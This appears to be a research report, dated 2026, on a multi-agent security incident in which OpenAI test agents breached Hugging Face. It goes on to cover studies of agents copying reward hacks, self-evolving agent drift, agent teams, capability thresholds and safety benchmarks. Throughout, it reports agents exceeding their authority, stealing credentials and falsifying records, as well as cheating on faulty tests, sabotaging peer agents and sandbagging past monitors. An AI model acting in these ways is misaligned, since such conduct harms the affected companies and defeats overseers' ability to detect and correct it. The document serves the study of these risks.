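The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had complete control of at least one machine. They took credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging system, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Other people download and run them, so tampering could have spread the harm far beyond Hugging Face. The agents also used four accounts on other services, two of them only to read data.

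OpenAI suffered a serious breach too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On the same day, in a separate test, agents running another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to get administrator access without repeating the original break-in. OpenAI had done nothing about the keys and code because it didn't know they were there.

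OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data. Both companies could replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected systems, so the damage was recoverable. The attack was also not a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for them, because OpenAI had started these runs. But agents with administrator control and access to monitoring credentials had some of what they would need for a rogue deployment.

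OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning a harmful but limited event that shows a larger danger is real. The incident is strong evidence about groups of agents with hacking skills, large budgets and few safeguards. It is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use, which have more safeguards and are not usually instructed to hack.

### The signs OpenAI missed

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the first message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, security staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The leaders of that response did not grasp the board's importance, and the tests were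 running again two days later.

Even after Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible about a week after the breach.

OpenAI's staff thus had much of the necessary information by early July, but it was scattered across different teams. The security staff repaired the server, the part of the problem they could see, but had less reason to ask why agents with separate tasks were working together. OpenAI's two accounts from August 26 differ slightly on how much the company was at fault. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while the shorter account says they "should have".

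OpenAI already had software that searched chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic as a guide to the next incident, because OpenAI had improved the software's ability to find this kind of behavior. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue.

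### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and stopped training models derived from it. It removed Artifactory from the research environment and put more barriers between high-risk tests and the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards models for success) on the latest models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

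OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the training or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the June alert had been classed as that severe, the staff on call would have had to pause the test under this rule unless they could show that the alarm was false.

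OpenAI is also changing what it rewards, with two goals: that models recognise a broken task and then ask for help or stop, and that they distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 give some support to the first goal, since practice on impossible tasks reduced that model's biased reasoning. The second is harder to get right, because agents that work in teams must still accept legitimate requests from one another.

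OpenAI may face legal consequences. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and Axios reported that attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents.

Much of OpenAI's plan depends on agents continuing to reason openly. The agents in this case were unusually open. They wrote that their actions were unauthorised, and made no apparent attempt to disguise their chains of thought even when they were trying to falsify their records. The misleading reasoning of Mythos 5 and the less revealing reasoning of Astra suggest that monitoring chains of thought may catch less of what newer agents do.

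## Experiments on groups of agents: how conduct spreads and when groups do better

One of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face justified carrying on by writing that its peers were doing it. Researchers can test how much peer influence matters by giving two sets of agents the same task and changing only what the agents see of one another. They can also test whether a group achieves more than one agent would with the same computing budget.

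### How Vaid tested whether cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy cheating from teammates. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, sample size and predictions before it began.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it passed the faulty test with a trick like this, but not if it used a general formula that happened to fit. In most experiments,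 software flagged suspicious code, and language models then decided whether it was cheating, without knowing which experimental condition it came from.

Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Submissions were usually labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" if they failed, so cheats were labelled "accepted" and correct code "rejected". In the first team experiment, the entries came from live teammates. In many of the later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat that a real agent had written and changed one feature of the record at a time.

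The total of 20,111 agents is a count of model sessions, so an agent that played several rounds is counted once per round. Of these sessions, 16,129 used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The other five frontier models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and four more from OpenAI.

### What made agents copy a cheat

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't receive it. So the first cheating came from how the instructions described success.

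Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures seem to come from the live teams, where a problem that tempted one agent probably tempted its teammates too. The planted records avoid this confound. When Vaid added one accepted cheat, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. The same change raised the share for gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

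Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record (34%) also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. First, agents treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, which is why changing only the label changes how many of them copy the cheat. Second, the record shows agents how to cheat, since the cheat is the only code they can see that passes every test. Labeling a cheat "rejected" removes the permission but leaves the code for other agents to read. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better, though Vaid has not tried it.

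Warnings worked much better when they came early. In each warning, an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it. With one unlabelled cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. The Hugging Face attack had few such warnings because agents that disapproved mostly left quietly.

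The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights did not change in these experiments, so most of the effect disappeared when the conversation ended. Training, by contrast, had probably given OpenAI's research model its habit of using message boards.

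### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed.

In the first round after the cheat, 11% of agents cheated. Three rounds later, 30% cheated when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

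The 44% figure is weaker evidence of causation than the planted records are, because Vaid chose which agents sat next to the original cheater, but every later exposure depended on what other agents did. Agents can also start cheating without seeing another agent cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Some of the growth in the networks may therefore have come from watching honest code fail. Cheating also depended heavily on the task. On the second of the two problems Vaid used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

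### How far the result extends

Vaid's experiments provide strong evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes several OpenAI models to cheat on a task that they can't pass honestly. They don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work, because Vaid planted it in most experiments. They also don't show that agents would copy something worse. Cheating on a faulty programming test hurts nobody, and in July some agents refused to attack a real company even while others were doing it.

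The July agents were also a self-selected group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find OpenAI's message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been easier to influence because their peers gave them a justification for what they were already doing. An experiment that exposes randomly chosen agents to a cheat avoids this self-selection, but it can't measure how much of the July attack was due to influence.

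Other researchers have found that cheating spreads, though not always among the same models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated, then gave those models' code to other models as examples. After ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied the cheating and the only Anthropic model did not, so knowing which company made an agent is a poor guide to whether it will resist.

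How readily a cheat spread also depended on how it looked. The one that spread best was a configuration file that looked like an ordinary part of the test setup. When the cheat was a bare command that ended the test early, Opus 4.7 copied it only 19% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that on hard problems, cheating could continue along a chain of agents after the original cheater had left, but across the full set of problems, honest solutions usually diluted it. Code review let fewer cheats through, but reviewers also sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

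*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines ideas and goals that agents persuade one another to adopt. An agent can save such an idea in a file, where it survives after the agent's working context is cleared, and then pass it on. The idea did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. This agrees with Vaid's finding on early warnings, though a warning is easier to write when someone already knows what will spread.

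### Groups that train on their own output

If agents also learn from one another's output, bad conduct could become part of the models themselves. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that a society of agents can't combine continuous self-improvement, complete isolation from human input, and safety that never declines.

Their argument starts with an ideal distribution of outputs, π\*, which represents what people would consider safe. In each round *t*, the agents produce outputs according to a distribution *P*ₜ. The system takes a sample of *N* outputs and trains every agent to make outputs like those more likely. Isolation means that the next state of the system, Θₜ₊₁, depends on human standards only through its current state, Θₜ. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

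*I*(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θₜ),

where *I* measures how much information the system contains about π\*. The system can lose information about human standards but can't gain any.

The system might lose some safe behavior because the sample used for training happens not to include it. If a safe behavior *A* has probability *P*ₜ(*A*), the chance that it is missing from a sample of *N* outputs is (1 − *P*ₜ(*A*))^*N*. For example, if an agent gives a particular careful refusal once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 will contain no example of it about 90% of the time, and nothing in that round's training will then maintain it. Wang and colleagues assume that behavior missing in this way tends to fade, which moves the system further from π\*.

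This supports a weaker conclusion than "impossible". The inequality allows the information to stay constant, so the decline depends on the assumption about fading. The theorem also applies only once some safe behavior has already become rare, and its corollary is that isolated systems "typically" degrade. A model can also be very far from π\* without being dangerous, as it would be if it collapsed into repeating one harmless sentence. Rare harmful outputs can vanish from a sample just as rare safe ones can.

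Moltbook doesn't meet the assumptions of the theorem, which is about isolated training. Its posts could enter an agent's memory, but the site did not retrain the underlying models, and people prompted or wrote many of the posts. Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed society and present episodes such as the lobster religion as evidence of decay, but these episodes can't test the theorem.

Their experiment comes closer. They put Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through 20 rounds of self-improvement using two methods. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of its answers to attack prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and its accuracy on a truthfulness test fell. When the model only accumulated memories, its resistance to attacks declined more slowly but its truthfulness declined faster. The model was already easy to attack at the start. The experiment lacks a comparison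 group that learned from outside data, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

Proposed remedies include having people or software check the training data, adding fresh data from outside, and regularly returning to an earlier version that passed its safety checks. The first two end the isolation, and AI companies already do both to some extent. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of drift as a possible mechanism rather than a law. They are more concerned about repair. If an agent has turned a bad memory into a rule or a tool, deleting the memory may leave that rule or tool in place, and researchers have rarely tested whether repairs also remove what the agent derived from the memory.

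### The patchwork argument

The experiments described so far examine what agents are willing to do, while Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what agents can do together in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release.

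One argument starts from the uneven skills of current models, which can solve very hard problems and fail at easy ones. Agents also have different tools and software around them, so one can often do what another can't. Businesses have little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist is good enough, which encourages this specialisation. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and hand over work. If enough agents with complementary skills can do this, the network might cover the full range of human tasks.

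In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. A network that also hired people for narrow jobs would still count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, as long as the agents set the goals.

A network of agents could become generally capable without anyone noticing. The ability might build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better way to distribute tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

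They propose four layers of safeguards:

- **Market design.** Agents would trade services inside a controlled economy, with gated connections to the outside world. They would have identities tied to legal owners, post deposits that they lose for misconduct, and pay for the costs they impose on others. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that grew too fast.
- **Baseline safety.** Each agent would have to resist manipulation, run in its own sandbox and stop reliably when an authorised person tells it to.
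- **Monitoring.** People and software would watch the whole network for dangerous patterns and keep records from which investigators could reconstruct a failure.
- **Regulation.** Law, insurance and international standards would assign responsibility for harm that no single agent caused.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) shows how much the first layer would have to change. By default, an agent economy forms without being planned and has fully open boundaries, so its agents are taking part in the human economy. The agents on DseWiki were not part of a controlled market and needed only a page that anyone could edit.

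Tomašev and colleagues recognise several difficulties. A market is useful because it affects the real world, but every connection that lets it do so is also a way out of the market. Human reviewers could face more decisions than they can check. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The layers protect one another only if they fail for different reasons, which is less likely if the agents, their judges and their monitors run on similar models.

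### Where teams gain and where they lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report the broadest test of whether teams of agents are more capable than single agents. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same tools and the same total amount of computation, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

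Agents in an independent team never communicated, and the software simply joined their outputs. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned and checked work. Agents in a decentralised team debated with one another, and a hybrid team combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, team type and task set. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to a single agent.

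| Task set | Kind of work | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised (+80.8%) | independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised (+9.2%) | independent (−35%) |
| Workbench | office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised (+5.6%) | independent (−11%) |
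| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent (+1.7%) | 27.8%, centralised (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−2.1%) | 44.4%, independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−39.1%) | 17.0%, independent (−70.0%) |

Across all the tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. The large gain was in financial analysis, where agents could examine filings, news and operations separately before a coordinator combined their findings. Teams did badly at Minecraft planning because each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team spent much of its budget discussing steps that didn't need dividing.

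Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because decentralised teams did better than single agents on Workbench, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

The example that Tomašev and colleagues chose, financial analysis, is also the best case in the table. The Minecraft result weakens their argument less than it seems to, because a network could give a sequential task to its best single agent instead of splitting it up, though it would then do no better than that agent. The evidence supports large gains on some kinds of work, but it falls far short of showing that agents with limited abilities can combine to produce general ability.

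Fixing the budget is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but it is less useful for judging danger. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, while many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. Someone who launches a thousand agents usually gives each its own budget, so the group can do more in total even if it uses computing power less efficiently. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, also expect teams to become competitive when they have more computing power, or when a single agent can't make good use of everything in its context. Their theoretical argument for single agents relies on the same inequality that Wang and colleagues use, which implies that a message between agents can't contain more information than the material it summarises.

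### A search for security flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of teamwork on a task more directly relevant to harm. In the test, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

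That is about three times as many flaws per token, but the group was free to search more of the code. Anthropic had confined the separate agents to each project's core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods performed about equally well per token. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from being able to choose where to look. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so someone who wanted to find as many as possible would use both. The underlying model also made a large difference, since a group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

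Groups had more trouble when their members depended on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Agents running older models produced conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, regularly worked on shared files and still got its changes accepted.

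Newer studies also find limits to teamwork. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and that larger teams used more tokens on coordination. These results measure token use, not software quality.

These limits may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that many teams performed poorly because they relied on elaborate prompts, and that developers would start training agents to cooperate. OpenAI had already trained the research model behind the July attack this way. The models that Kim and colleagues tested are now at least a year old, so their losses are weak evidence about how agents trained to cooperate would perform.

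### Agents with conflicting instructions

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sabotaged one another without being told to. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite a program in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed the other agents' processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

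Each agent had a legitimate task, and the agents came into conflict only because they had to do their tasks on the same machine. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often with the agents cleaning up their malicious code and asking a person to decide. But some Mythos agents took control by force before making peace, and on a real company's server they might have done damage before the truce.

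### How errors multiply

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records and estimate how much extra work coordination failures create, not how many more wrong answers the teams give. Kim and colleagues put the amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3 times when it is measured by failed tasks.

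Based on average success rates, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralised teams 53.7%, and independent teams 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. A coordinator that checks the work therefore does help a team, but the difference is much smaller than that between 17.2 and 4.4.

Independent teams did badly partly because the software joined their outputs without comparing them, so one agent's mistake went straight into the answer. Working separately can be effective if there is a reliable way to choose the best attempt. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), software that kept the best of several separate attempts beat an interacting team on two optimisation problems. On one of them, finding a short route, the team's routes were 5% to 7% longer. Finding a working password or an exploitable flaw is similar, because one success is enough and the agent can tell when it has succeeded.

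### Shared blind spots

The usual reason to consult several agents is to have their mistakes cancel out, which works poorly if they make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

By a standard formula, averaging *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation *r* is worth about as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise their total above 1.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial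 to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and finds that some teams reach a hard limit of this kind.

Teams of small models have come close to such a ceiling. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), combining rough numerical estimates from teams of 30 typically reduced the error by only 1% or 2% compared with one agent. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to evidence cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

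The overlap depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* found that models' scores were positively correlated on the route problem but negatively correlated on a molecule design problem, so a mixed team would have more to gain there. Copies of one model can also catch one another's misconduct when assigned to look for it. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and rejected 171 of their 172 cheats.

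Even when agents have the right information between them, they may not use it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that those all four agents had favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Groups went wrong because the agents tended to settle on what they all knew.

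Shared blind spots reduce the risk from large groups by making a thousand copies less capable than a thousand different specialists, which counts against the patchwork argument. But they also increase the risk by making it more likely that all the copies will do the same harmful thing at once. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

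## How the risk from many agents is assessed

An agent that behaves well alone may cheat after it sees a teammate's cheating accepted, and agents that share a message board can learn things that none of them could learn alone. Most safety tests of AI models don't involve contact between agents. A company usually measures how well one model does at dangerous tasks and compares the result with a capability threshold. METR has tried examining a whole company instead, including the agents it runs, the systems they can reach, and the people and software that watch them.

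### How a capability threshold works

A company sets a capability threshold by naming an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, deciding how to test for it, and committing to extra safeguards for any model that has it. All the leading developers agreed to set such thresholds under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them to have safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a METR survey of 12 published policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. The thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so two companies can claim similar commitments while one releases its models much faster.

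OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. For hacking ability, it has a level called High and a more serious one called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

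Both conditions describe what a model can do, but not how many copies are running, whether the copies can communicate, or how long they keep their passwords.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

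The evidence came from automated tests and from experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included material from the test, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. No single score marked the threshold, so OpenAI had to judge whether the results together met the definition.

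The rating required safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model acting without authority. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To catch unauthorised actions, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers use it with tools, and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now isolates such models more strictly during development and evaluates their alignment before its own staff may use them. OpenAI paused some training after the July attack and restarted the largest run on August 28.

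OpenAI has also rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical. In December AISI reported that both models had broken into its hardest practice network in every completed run. AISI thinks this supports the rating, although nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

### What the rating leaves out

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the level at which the company's strictest safeguards begin, so neither of the models that attacked Hugging Face had that rating. Yet about 700 agents running on those models, with a message board, did serious harm. This doesn't show that OpenAI put the threshold in the wrong place, because a threshold can measure one model's skill well and still be a poor guide to what hundreds of copies will do together.

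OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products, which were off during the test, would have prevented the attack. Extending Astra's safeguards to development matters because safeguards that begin at release can't protect anyone from earlier tests.

After rating a model, a company may also change how agents use it. On September 29, nearly four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its system card, which describes the model's safety testing. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI says dots rely on existing abilities. Under a capability threshold, they would therefore be rated the same as Astra in a chat window. But an always-on agent has more time to cause harm and may keep its permissions for longer.

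Where evidence is mixed, outsiders may also disagree with a company about whether its model has crossed a threshold, even if they agree about how dangerous the model is. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

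Outside testers often have too little access to a model to check it properly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are also learning to recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them. This could make a low score from a future model much less reassuring, though it can't have hidden Astra's hacking ability, which OpenAI gave the highest rating anyway.

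OpenAI does test conduct as well as skill. After July it took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, tried to get into these systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is an encouraging result on one of the main causes of the attack. But OpenAI's description mentions no other agents in these tests, and in July some hesitant agents went ahead after a message from another agent.

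### A worked example with 10,000 runs

Suppose a company launches 10,000 runs, and each has a 0.1% chance of opening an unsanctioned channel, such as a hidden message board. On average, 10 runs will open one. If the runs are independent, the chance that none does is 0.999^10,000, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

If 5% of the other 9,990 agents find a channel and use it, about 500 more take part.

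A test of isolated agents can estimate the 0.1% rate, but only with many runs. In a test of 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that no agent opens a channel. The testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an agent open one at least once.

The same test can't estimate the 5%, however many runs it includes, because isolated agents have no channel to find. An agent that would never open a channel itself passes every time, but it may still be one of the 500 that join. To measure the 5%, testers have to put a channel in the agents' environment and count how many use it, much as Vaid planted cheats and counted how many agents copied them.

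The 99.995% figure assumes that the runs are **independent**. Suppose instead that they come in 100 batches of 100, and all the agents in a batch do the same thing because they share a prompt and a faulty tool. The average number of agents that open a channel is still 10, but the chance that at least one does falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. When it does happen, at least 100 agents do it at once. Real runs probably fall between full independence and this batched case. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated on a larger scale if important institutions rely on the same models.

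The average can also hide which tasks carry the risk. If 1% of tasks are impossible, and agents open a channel on 10% of those and on none of the others, the overall rate is 0.1%. A test that used only possible tasks would find no channels.

The number of agents that join depends on how many **discover** the channel. If only 1% of the others find and use it, about 100 take part instead of 500. That percentage depends on what storage the agents have in common, how long they run, and whether they have a reason to look. It may also grow, because each agent that posts makes the channel easier to find.

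**Correction** can reduce the number of agents that take part if it comes early. If agents join at a steady rate over ten hours and staff close every channel after one hour, about 50 take part. But closing only the first channel would leave about nine others open in this example, and agents may open new ones. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within a day after the server was rebuilt.

The figures in the example are invented, but the July attack provides real ones. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 1,200 of them, or 12%, had joined the board (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Wijk and colleagues put the total in the tens of thousands and the share at no more than about 6%. With either estimate, the example's 5% is plausible for agents in conditions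 like those of the July attack, where many had impossible tasks.

A single agent started that board, although others might have done so if it hadn't. Something that few agents do can therefore lead to a large group. The example also includes only the number of agents that use a channel, not the harm they do. Agents on DseWiki mostly shared answers, whereas about 58% of those on the July board took part in a break-in.

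### What agent safety benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks, published between 2023 and 2026, that test how safely agents behave, and sorted the risks into ten categories. These include harmful requests, prompt injection, mistakes with tools, privacy, memory, loss of human control and interaction between agents.

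Benchmarks are most useful for problems that arise within a short task. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed about half of them even though no one tried to trick it. ToolEmu tests whether an agent causes damage by using tools carelessly, and even the safest agent in the original study failed 23.9% of the time.

The benchmarks touch on most kinds of risk, but Li and colleagues found that counting the topics covered often overstates how thoroughly each one is tested. Most use sandboxes and give agents limited freedom. They also concentrate on dangers that come from outside, such as a malicious user or a planted instruction, whereas no outsider told the agents on DseWiki or the July message board to break the rules.

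The results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. *W* was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement (*p* = 0.94). Some disagreement is reasonable, because a model that resists planted instructions may still cheat on a hard task. But the disagreement means a company can't use one good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general.

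Assessments are particularly weak on long runs. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that risk can build up over many exchanges that each look harmless. The paper offers a framework rather than new measurements, but other evidence supports its argument. A study cited by Li and colleagues found that models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% when they worked with more than 100,000 tokens of text. A test that ends after 20 actions would also miss behavior like that of Mythos 5, which took more than 1,300 actions to publish its malicious package.

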